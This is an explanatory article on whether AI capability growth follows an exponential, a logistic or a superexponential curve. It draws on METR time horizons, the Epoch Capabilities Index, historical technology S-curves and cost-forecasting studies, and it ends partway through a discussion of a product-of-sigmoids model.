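# Whether AI progress is exponential or a series of S-curves, and what that means for the timing of takeoff

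## Growth curves, and how AI capability is measured

Since about 2019, AI has improved along what looks like an exponential path, at least on the charts that researchers cite most. Exponential growth can't continue forever in a finite world, and technologies often follow an S-curve instead, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then flattens as it nears a limit. But that principle alone can't be used to predict when AI progress will slow. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of components on a computer chip, held for more than 50 years, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and anyone who announced its end on principle would have been wrong for most of that time. To predict when AI progress will slow, a forecaster needs an estimate of how far off the limit is and a measure of AI capability that gives "slowing" a definite meaning, which is harder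 to find than it may seem.

### Exponential, logistic and superexponential growth

A quantity N grows exponentially when it rises by a constant proportion per unit of time:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

Here N₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant at ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r. With r = 0.69 per year, the quantity doubles every year, regardless of its size.

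The logistic curve is the standard S-curve. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published it in 1838 to describe populations that run short of resources. It adds a ceiling, K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), which gives N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀)·e^(−rt))

While N is much smaller than K, the bracket in the first formula is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential at rate r. As N rises, the bracket shrinks, so the proportional growth rate falls to 90% of its original value at a tenth of the ceiling and to 50% at half the ceiling. The absolute gain per year peaks at rK/4 at the inflection point, N = K/2, when the quantity has less than one doubling left, and then declines.

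Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. A simple form is dN/dt = rN^(1+a), where a > 0. This formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula can only describe growth over a limited period.

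| Year | Exponential (doubles yearly) | Logistic (same r, ceiling 100) | Superexponential (each doubling 10% shorter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 28.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 415 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | about 39,700 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | infinite |

After two years the three columns still lie within about a tenth of the exponential.

On a linear axis, the exponential and the superexponential both look like a flat line that suddenly turns upward, and the logistic looks like an S. The curves are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. The exponential becomes a straight line, the superexponential bends upward, and the logistic starts out straight and then flattens because its proportional growth keeps falling. A slowdown also shows up earlier on a logarithmic axis. Between years 4 and 6, the logistic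 column gains 25 points, up from 10 in the previous two years, but it multiplies by 2.8, down from 3.6. Changes of pace in AI data are also easier to see on a logarithmic axis, as Fox shows for a 2024 speed-up in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

The formula also shows how much the ceiling affects timing. The logistic in the table reaches its inflection point after 6.6 years. With a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100, it would get there after 10.0 years. A tenfold higher ceiling therefore delays the inflection point by only 3.3 doubling times, which is just under two years for something that doubles every seven months. So even a crude estimate of the ceiling would considerably narrow the date of the inflection point, which could be almost anything without one.

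### Accuracy, time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The simplest measure of AI capability is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. No model can score above 100%, so every accuracy curve must flatten, however fast the models improve. Errors in the answer key can lower the ceiling, and guessing raises the floor (to 25% on a test with four options per question). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. This flattening is a property of the test, and a model that moves from 97% to 98% may have improved greatly on problems the test does not contain.

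METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, avoids the 100% limit by expressing capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals worked on most of them against the clock, for 2,529 hours in total, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. For every model the researchers fitted a logistic curve, with task length on the horizontal axis in place of the calendar:

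probability of success = σ(β·(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon might then succeed in 80% of attempts at 24-minute tasks. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic time axis, so the same model would succeed in 20% of attempts at ten-hour tasks.

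The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI agent can complete. People often take it for the time an agent can work unattended, but agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) credits the horizon with putting very different tasks on a single scale, in a field that has often lacked a good measure of capability to plot over time.

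The logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with release date, though researchers dispute which curve fits best. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025 (95% interval 166 to 240 days), rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. The horizon has no maximum by definition, but measuring it requires long tasks, which are in limited supply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks. It published a further update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's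 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models still did worse where success depends on judgement.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It too rests on a logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues set out:

expected score = σ(α·(C − D))

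C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while Epoch infers it from model scores. If the same models do worse on one benchmark than on another, the first is harder. Chains of overlaps in which models took which tests make it possible to compare two models that never took the same one. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

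This scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the differences C − D unchanged, and halving every C and D while doubling every α leaves the products α(C − D) unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A benchmark's slope, α, determines how many index points a model must gain to raise its score by a given amount. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark of the same estimated difficulty.

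### One set of models, three shapes

Neither release dates nor computing power entered the fit by Ho and colleagues. The estimated capability of the best models still rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 a year on the raw scale that they used before the rescaling to 130 and 150. When they compared these estimates with METR's data, capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), through the formula

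time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

The next table applies this to an imaginary series of models that starts at GPT-4's estimated capability, 1.60, and gains 0.55 a year. The last column adds an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2.70 and slope 4.

| Year | Capability C | Time horizon | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 1% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 10% |
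| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 3.80 | 210 hours | 99% |

Capability rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially (7.6-fold a year), and accuracy follows an S-curve. Someone who saw only the accuracy column would conclude that two years of breakthroughs had been followed by a stall.

The straight line is as much a convention as the other two shapes. If Q = e^C and E = e^D, the formula for the expected score becomes Q^α / (Q^α + E^α). This predicts exactly the same score as before for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result could favour C over Q. Yet Q grows exponentially, doubling about every 15 months. Epoch AI intends a gain of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but warns that other things people care about need not be linear in it. When the index launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon.

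Measuring the time horizon in hours, a natural unit, only partly avoids this problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, using a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result undermines the practice of treating equal proportional increases in the horizon as equal gains in ability.

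Some claims still hold after a change of scale, provided that the change keeps the better model ahead. The order of the models is then the same by definition. Rankings are fairly similar even between scales built from different data. *Messier* (2026) compares its own ranking of 74 models with Epoch's and finds a rank correlation of 0.84. The date at which models cross a threshold also stays the same, as long as the threshold is converted to the new scale. In the table, "capability 2.70", "3.6 hours" and "50%" are the same threshold, crossed in year 2. With real models the conversion is less exact, and the dates agree less closely.

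A sudden break in pace also survives a change of measure. If a smooth function g converts capability C into another measure, the new measure rises at speed g′(C)·dC/dt. Because g′(C) is the same just before and just after the break, the ratio of the two speeds is the same in both measures. Ho and colleagues found such a break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. They compared it with METR's finding that the doubling time of the horizon may have dropped from seven months to four in 2024, a factor of 1.75. The two measures set difficulty in different ways, so a similar speed-up at a similar time in both is better evidence than either alone. It is not conclusive, because the method Ho and colleagues used also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none.

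Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure capability, and so do doubling times, percentage growth rates and the claim that one model is twice as capable as another. Gradual acceleration also depends on the scale, because a suitable change of scale can straighten any smooth rising curve. If capability stops rising altogether, it stops on every scale, but a slowdown may come from the choice of scale.

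Two charts can also disagree because they cover different tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026 at around 16 hours, set off alarm online. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same model was not far off trend on the ECI. If the charts differed only in their units, a sudden jump should show on both. But METR's tasks are mainly software, while the ECI is broader.

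### Capability, adoption and output

All these measures concern capability, meaning what a model can do when tested. Adoption is how much people and firms use AI. Economic output is the value of the goods and services the economy produces, with or without AI. Capability, adoption and output can each grow along a different curve.

An eight-hour horizon, for example, does not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. METR points out that most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The human times also come from people with about as little context as a new hire, which can greatly overstate the horizon. On a small set of METR's own code fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. If horizons were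 overstated by that much, the doubling time would not change, but at one doubling every seven months, any given milestone would come roughly 16 to 29 months later.

The gap may also be widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than benchmark trends imply, and that the difference is growing. If he is right, the trends overstate both how long a task AI can handle in practice and how fast that length is increasing. Adoption adds more delay, because a firm has to trust a system before it hands over work. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, points out that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to do that.

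Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Takeoff is the period in which AI's economic effects go from modest to transformative, and its timing covers both when that period starts and how long it lasts. Because both terms are defined by economic effects, no time horizon or ECI score marks the beginning of takeoff. Capability could level off while economic output kept rising for years, as firms learned to use the models they already had. It is also possible that the time horizon would keep doubling while output hardly moved, because everything else had to wait for some slow step that the models could not perform.

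## How one technology rises, slows and is replaced

Adoption and performance can both follow an S-curve, but for different reasons. Adoption levels off when nearly everyone who wants a technology has it, while performance levels off when further improvement becomes too difficult or too expensive. Lyneis (1993), in *A Dynamic Model of Technology Diffusion*, charts them separately, using diffusion curves for a product's spread among users and price-performance curves for its quality and cost. Readers can easily mistake evidence for one kind of S-curve for evidence of the other, and the evidence for adoption S-curves is much better.

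### Running out of buyers

The usual model of diffusion works like an epidemic. In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield proposed a contagion model, in which firms take up a new technique partly because other firms already have. Let f be the share of potential adopters who have adopted. If adopters and non-adopters meet at random, the number of meetings between them is proportional to f(1 − f), so

df/dt = r·f(1 − f)

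This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. At first, nearly everyone an adopter meets has yet to adopt. Later, most meetings are between people who both have the product already, and those meetings produce no new adopters. Adoption would follow the same curve even if the product never changed.

John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric applied the same equation in 1971 to one product replacing another. They assumed that both products meet the same need, that the new one eventually displaces the old one completely, and that the proportional growth of the new one's share depends on how much of the old one is left. With f as the new product's market share, the solution is

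f/(1 − f) = exp(r(t − t₀))

The left side is the ratio of the new technology's market share to the old one's, and t₀ is the date when each has half the market. The new technology's share cannot pass 100%, but the ratio keeps growing exponentially, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

One of their cases was the replacement of soap by synthetic detergents in the United States. Fisher and Pry put the midpoint at about 1951 and the time from a 10% share to a 90% share at about 8.75 years. Over that stretch the ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so r = ln 81 / 8.75, or about 0.50 per year. The ratio of detergent to soap therefore doubled about every 17 months. The formula gives these shares:

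| Year | Ratio of detergent to soap | Detergent's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1947 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1949 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 1951 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1953 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 1955 | 7.5 | 88% |

A forecaster who knew the ceiling could have worked out the rest from the first two rows, because two points fix a straight line. If the forecaster had instead believed that detergents would never win more than 60% of the market, the same two early shares would have led to a forecast of 57% for 1955 instead of 88%. For market shares, 100% is at least a natural guess for the ceiling, and it is often right.

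*An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) points to well-known empirical work in which one technology replaces another along a gradual S-shaped curve. But in many real cases, according to Dattée (2017), sales of the old technology drop suddenly where the standard models predict a smooth decline. So even when the ceiling is known, forecasts of the final stage's timing can be far off.

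### Running out of improvements

Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, did much to popularize the performance S-curve with his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). In his account, early work on a new design yields little, because engineers are still learning and many experiments fail. Once they understand the design, progress is fast. Then the design nears a physical limit, and each year of work improves it less than the one before.

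Foster's horizontal axis is effort, such as money or engineers' time. Most people who draw technology S-curves put the calendar there instead, which can hide the flattening. If P is performance and E is cumulative effort, then

dP/dt = (dP/dE)·(dE/dt)

The rate of progress depends on the return to effort and the rate of spending. When returns fall, progress continues at the same rate as long as spending rises enough to make up for it.

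Suppose performance is a logistic function of effort, and a design has reached 50% of its limit. Its makers want to gain ten percentage points a year. If the first ten points cost $100 million, the next three ten-point gains cost $109 million, $133 million and $200 million. Performance plotted against time rises in a straight line from 50% to 90% of the limit, even though returns on effort have halved. Getting from 90% to 99% would then cost $591 million, so progress would seem to slow abruptly in the first year the budget stopped growing.

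Performance can also level off over time because funders lose interest, even if the technology is far from its limit. The METR and ECI charts both plot models by release date, so you can't tell from either chart alone whether returns are steady or are falling while rising investment makes up the difference.

### The airspeed record

The official airspeed record is a good example of replacement, and of what happens when no replacement comes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the record's history as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it reached its limits and was then replaced by a better one.

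In April 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt Me 209 set a speed record of 755 km/h that no piston-engined aircraft officially beat for 30 years. The tips of a propeller move faster than the aircraft and lose efficiency as they approach the speed of sound, so extra engine power added less and less speed. Jet engines avoided this problem by doing without the propeller. A Gloster Meteor flew at 976 km/h in November 1945, and by July 1976 the Lockheed SR-71 had raised the record to about 3,530 km/h, where it still stands.

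Astral Codex Ten tentatively credits the last stretch to ramjets, which use the aircraft's own speed to compress the incoming air, and puts their limit at about 3,500 km/h. The SR-71 actually had turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. The X-15, a rocket plane released in flight from a bomber, had also flown faster than that limit, reaching about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but it falls outside the category of the official record.

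So physics alone does not explain the plateau since 1976. Astral Codex Ten also attributes it to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better, and that part of the explanation holds up well. Few customers needed to fly faster than the SR-71, and going faster was very expensive. A forecaster in 1970 would have needed an engineer's estimate of what each type of engine could do and an economist's estimate of who would pay for the next one. Fifty years of flat data would not have been enough to tell the two causes apart.

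### Tests on individual technologies

Clayton Christensen tested the performance S-curve on the disk drive industry in two 1992 papers. The first covered components, such as the heads that read and write data. Component performance followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different points for different firms. Some firms kept improving a component technology after rivals had given up on it, and got far more performance from it. Christensen concluded that progress may stall because managers believe a technology is near its limit and move their engineers elsewhere.

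His second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), covered architectural innovation, in which a firm rearranges familiar components into a new design. New entrants had an advantage in this kind of innovation, but not in new components. Typically, the new design was a smaller disk drive that stored less than established customers wanted. It sold first to makers of smaller computers and improved in that market until it was good enough for the established customers too. On a chart of storage capacity, the successor would have looked inferior for years before it took over.

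These were case studies of a single industry. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis (2005), covers 14 technologies in four markets, including computer printers and display monitors. Performance mostly stood still for long periods and then jumped, and the paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed several times and sometimes never. These findings contradict the textbook picture, in which each new technology starts below the old one, follows an S-curve, crosses the old one's path once and finishes above it. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) gives an example from lighting, where gas-discharge lamps stagnated and then regained the lead after almost 20 years, so even a plateau that long did not mean the technology had reached its limit.

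*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), which Tellis co-wrote, builds a forecasting model on this pattern, called Step And Wait. The model predicts how long a technology will go without improving and how large the next improvement will be. The paper compares it with eight other models, including the exponential and three kinds of S-curve, on 25 technologies in six markets (804 technology-years). For a fair comparison, the researchers also gave the smooth curves the same explanatory variables, such as the number of competing technologies. Step And Wait still predicted better than the traditional methods.

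Their review of earlier research also lists several reasons why a technology might mature, only some of which involve physical limits. A system can become too large or complex to improve. Engineers can use up the promising combinations of known parts. Firms can also abandon a technology in a cascade, each leaving because others have. This last reason resembles what Christensen saw in disk drives, and it means the ceiling depends partly on what people expect.

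### Tests on cost

Research on costs gives a more orderly picture. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues assembled cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, in series covering 10 to 39 years. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to the data up to a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

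Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, gave the best forecasts. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was nearly as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better, and that the two laws usually err in the same direction.

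Nagy and colleagues credit Devendra Sahal with a simple explanation for the near tie. Cumulative production usually grows roughly exponentially. If it grows at rate g while cost falls exponentially at rate m, as in Moore's law, then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g. That is Wright's law, so the two laws are indistinguishable under these conditions.

Wright's law and Moore's law would predict different costs if production stopped growing. If cumulative production has been doubling every four years, with each doubling cutting cost by 20%, and annual output then stays constant, the next doubling takes 5.8 years and the one after that 11.5. Cost would fall more and more slowly under Wright's law, but at the same rate as before under Moore's law. Foster's curve raises the same problem, with effort in place of cumulative production. Production rarely fell in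 the data, so few cases could show which law is right.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far off such forecasts tend to be. Nagy and colleagues had fitted trend lines, which treat each deviation as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock is permanent, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error (with K known) is

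K²·(τ + τ²/m)

The first term is the error from shocks that accumulate, and the second is the error from misestimating the slope. When the slope is estimated from five yearly changes, a forecast five years ahead has an expected squared error of 10K², half of it from the slope. At 20 years ahead, the expected squared error is 100K², with 80% from the slope. A short record therefore adds much more error to long forecasts than to short ones, even when the underlying trend never changes.

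Farmer and Lafond ran 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Years of fast progress tended to cluster, as did slow years, and the model fitted well once they allowed for this. They then applied it to solar panels, whose inflation-adjusted price per watt had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, and by about 10% a year since 1980. With their parameters, the median forecast for 2030 is 15 cents per watt, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a 95% interval from about 2 cents to $1.18. They put the chance of no decline at roughly 5%.

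If the costs of most technologies were levelling off towards a floor, the hindcasts should have been too optimistic, and increasingly so further ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that actual progress was slightly slower than forecast at long range, but the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that there was some evidence of bias, but from far fewer technologies. Assuming a constant rate of improvement therefore worked well for forecasts a decade ahead, and was perhaps slightly optimistic for two decades.

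This does not show that S-curves are wrong, for two reasons. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it removes any whose costs were already flat throughout the record. And none of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues tested has a ceiling or a floor, so they did not test an S-curve. An S-curve might not have forecast best, because its unknown ceiling is an extra number to estimate, and one formula with an extra variable fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they excluded it.

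Sood and colleagues found that Moore's law does not hold for all technologies even within one market. They saw jumps and waits rather than these smooth costs, probably partly because they measured something different. They tracked performance, such as the resolution of a screen, which can jump when a new product comes out, while unit cost also reflects many small savings in manufacturing. A random walk also allows good and bad years, provided that they average out to a steady rate. A technology could easily improve in steps from year to year and still look exponential over three decades.

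### When the successor arrives with a jump

A new technology can lift a measure of performance far above the old trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, has looked for such jumps and measures each one in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and suddenly rose by 100, the jump would count as about 100 years of progress.

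*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends, in which ten events clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at once. For example, the first nuclear weapons did this for explosive power per unit weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable did it for the speed of sending messages across the ocean. The paper also counts five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists another 53 events that were smaller or less certain than the top ten.

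These numbers do not show how common jumps are. The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many from people AI Impacts had asked on sites such as Facebook and Quora, and people naturally suggested dramatic cases. AI Impacts says that it did not choose its trends at random and is not estimating a frequency. The survey does establish that a long, steady trend can still jump suddenly upwards. Whether there is a jump also depends on what is measured. For example, the telegraph greatly increased the speed of messages across the Atlantic but not the speed of passengers.

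### How often anyone knew the ceiling

S-curves describe many technologies whose history is over. Detergents replaced soap along a roughly logistic curve, and propeller aircraft stopped getting much faster. But anyone who fits a curve afterwards knows where the technology stopped. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling while the technology is still improving, and the record of such estimates is much less encouraging. Firms in the same industry disagreed about the limits of the same disk drive components. Lamps started to improve again after stalling for almost 20 years. The forecasts that did well across many technologies, such as the hindcasts on cost, did not include a ceiling.

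S-curve ceilings were easiest to know when arithmetic or physics set them. A market share cannot exceed 100%, and physicists can sometimes calculate a limit decades before engineers get close to it. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated that a simple silicon solar cell could turn at most about 30% of the energy in sunlight into electricity. The best silicon cells now convert roughly 27%, still below that limit.

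Shockley and Queisser were right about the limit on solar cell efficiency, but it would have been a poor guide to the future of solar power because efficiency turned out to matter much less than cost. Efficiency could at most double or triple from its 1961 level, whereas the price per watt fell more than a thousandfold between 1956 and 2013, mainly because manufacturers learned to make cells far more cheaply.

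## When successive S-curves add up to an exponential

The airspeed record and the price of solar panels both improved through many separate advances, but the record stalled while the price kept falling. So a succession of S-curves may or may not look like an exponential, depending on how large each new curve is compared with those before it, how long it takes to arrive, and whether the gains add or multiply.

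### Adding curves

Suppose that a total is the sum of many logistic curves with the same steepness r, and that their inflection points are T years apart:

N(t) = Σ Kᵢ / (1 + e^(−r(t − iT)))

Kᵢ is the ceiling of curve number i. If all the ceilings are equal, each curve adds the same amount and the total rises linearly on average. The second curve doubles it, but the tenth adds only 11%. For exponential growth the ceilings have to rise too. Suppose each is q times the last. After T years, every curve has reached the stage its predecessor was at before, with a ceiling q times as high, so

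N(t + T) = q·N(t)

The total therefore multiplies by q every T years, so its average doubling time is T/log₂ q. This is exact for an endless series of curves and nearly exact once several have passed.

If the ceilings still rise by a factor of q but each wait is 20% longer than the last, the doubling time also lengthens by 20% with each curve. If the waits get shorter, growth is superexponential. Both q and the wait T can vary without changing the average growth rate, as long as the ratio of log q to T stays constant. For example, a hundredfold rise after four years gives the same average growth rate as two tenfold rises, each after two years.

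The total also can't grow faster than r, however many curves are rising at once. Its proportional growth rate is a weighted average of the curves' own rates, and none of those ever exceeds r.

### Multiplying curves

Many improvements multiply. A chip that runs twice as fast and a program that needs half as many steps together make a calculation four times as fast. If each new component eventually multiplies the total by m, then

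N(t) = N₀ · Π [1 + (m − 1)·σ(r(t − iT))]

Here σ is the logistic function from METR's formula, so each bracket rises from 1 to m along an S-curve. A fixed factor is already a proportional gain, and even spacing is all that exponential growth requires. If each component multiplies capability by 10 and one matures every 24 months, the average doubling time is

24 / log₂ 10 = 24 / 3.32 ≈ 7.2 months

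That is close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues estimated for the time horizon. The match isn't evidence that AI has had a tenfold breakthrough every two years, because threefold gains every 11.5 months would give the same doubling time.

If each step is tenfold, the fifth curve in a sum must have a ceiling 10,000 times as high as the first, while the fifth component of a product only has to multiply the total by ten again. A missing component also affects the sum and the product differently. In the table below, both totals start at 1 and a component matures every 24 months. The components of the sum add 9, 90, 900 and so on, so the sum matches the product as long as no component is missing.

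| Month | Every component arrives | Product without the third | Sum without the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 72 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 96 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,100 |
| 120 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99,100 |

Both totals stall for two years. The product then resumes its old growth rate but stays at a tenth of the trend, so every later milestone comes two years late. Its average doubling time over the decade is 9.0 months instead of 7.2. The sum almost catches up as soon as the fourth component matures, because that component is much larger than the missing one. This assumes the fourth can arrive on time without the third, which is doubtful when each technology builds on the last.

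### When the steps are visible

A logistic curve with growth rate r takes ln(81)/r to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996), in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, call this its characteristic duration. Whether a series of S-curves looks smooth or stepped depends mainly on how this duration compares with the time between successive curves.

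To see why, take the logarithm of the product and differentiate it. A component with its inflection point at iT contributes

r·[σ(u + ln m) − σ(u)], where u = r(t − iT)

to the growth rate. This contribution starts near zero, peaks while the component is rising and falls back to zero once it has matured. If the rises are long, neighbouring contributions overlap and fill the gaps between them. If they are short, growth comes in bursts. For tenfold components every 24 months, the formula gives:

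| Time from 10% to 90% | Fastest doubling time | Slowest doubling time | Furthest above the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 7.2 months | 7.3 months | under 1% |
| 24 months | 6.4 months | 8.2 months | 5% |
| 12 months | 3.6 months | 28 months | 37% |
| 6 months | 1.8 months | about 90 years | 87% |

When each S-curve takes as long to rise as the interval between successive curves, the total stays within about 5% of a perfect exponential. The confidence intervals around METR's latest time horizons are far too wide to reveal a deviation that small. If each curve rises in six months instead, the total climbs in steps, and progress would appear to have ended between them. A smooth curve is therefore compatible with a few large components that each take years to mature, and does not show that progress has a single steady cause.

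Real components arrive at irregular intervals. Suppose they arrive at random, one every 24 months on average. A decade would then bring five on average, with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. If each component multiplies the total by ten, one standard deviation changes the final total by a factor of about 170. If the same average growth came from 50 components that each raised the total by 26%, that factor would be only about 5. Many small advances can produce a fairly steady exponential without any coordination, but a few large ones can do so only with luck or something that regulates their timing.

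### A fixed set of components runs down

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have applied the product form to AI. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)· … ·σ(x − kα), with α ≥ 2

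Here x is time, in units that give every component an early growth rate of 1. The proof uses the fact that a sigmoid is close to an exponential before its inflection point and close to 1 well after it. Before any inflection, multiplying the k exponentials gives

B = e^(kx)·e^(−αk(k+1)/2)

The theorem then puts bounds on f in three periods, where j is the number of inflection points already passed:

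| Period | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | B/5 | B |
| jα ≤ x ≤ (j+1)α, for j from 0 to k−1 | e^(−α(k−j+1)(k−j)/2) / 20 | e^(−α(k−j−1)(k−j)/2) |
| x ≥ kα | 1/4 | 1 |

At first, f grows exponentially at rate k. After the last inflection point it can at most quadruple. For the middle period, Ge and colleagues give the approximation

f(x) ≈ e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and describe progress as continuing exponentially until the last inflection point, though they add that the base of the exponent decays along the way. If exponential growth means a fixed doubling time, the middle period is not exponential. The logarithm of this approximation has slope k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero.

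The bounds in the middle period are too wide to show this on their own. With α = 6 and two components still to reach their inflection points, they are a factor of about three million apart. Differentiating ln f gives the exact growth rate:

f′/f = Σ [1 − σ(x − iα)]

Each term is close to 1 before its component's inflection point, exactly one half at that point, and close to 0 afterwards. The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of components that have not yet saturated, and it drops by one at each inflection. If four components together double the total every 7 months, the doubling time lengthens to 9.3 months after the first inflection, 14 after the second and 28 after the third. After the fourth, growth nearly stops. If the inflections are closely spaced, the drops merge into a steady decline.

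In this form, growth can only slow down. But the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons has a different form:

time horizon = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning)

"Base" is a sigmoid for what a language model can do without special training in reasoning. "Reasoning" is a sigmoid for the gains from training models to work through a problem step by step, and is zero for models without this training. The γs are estimated constants.

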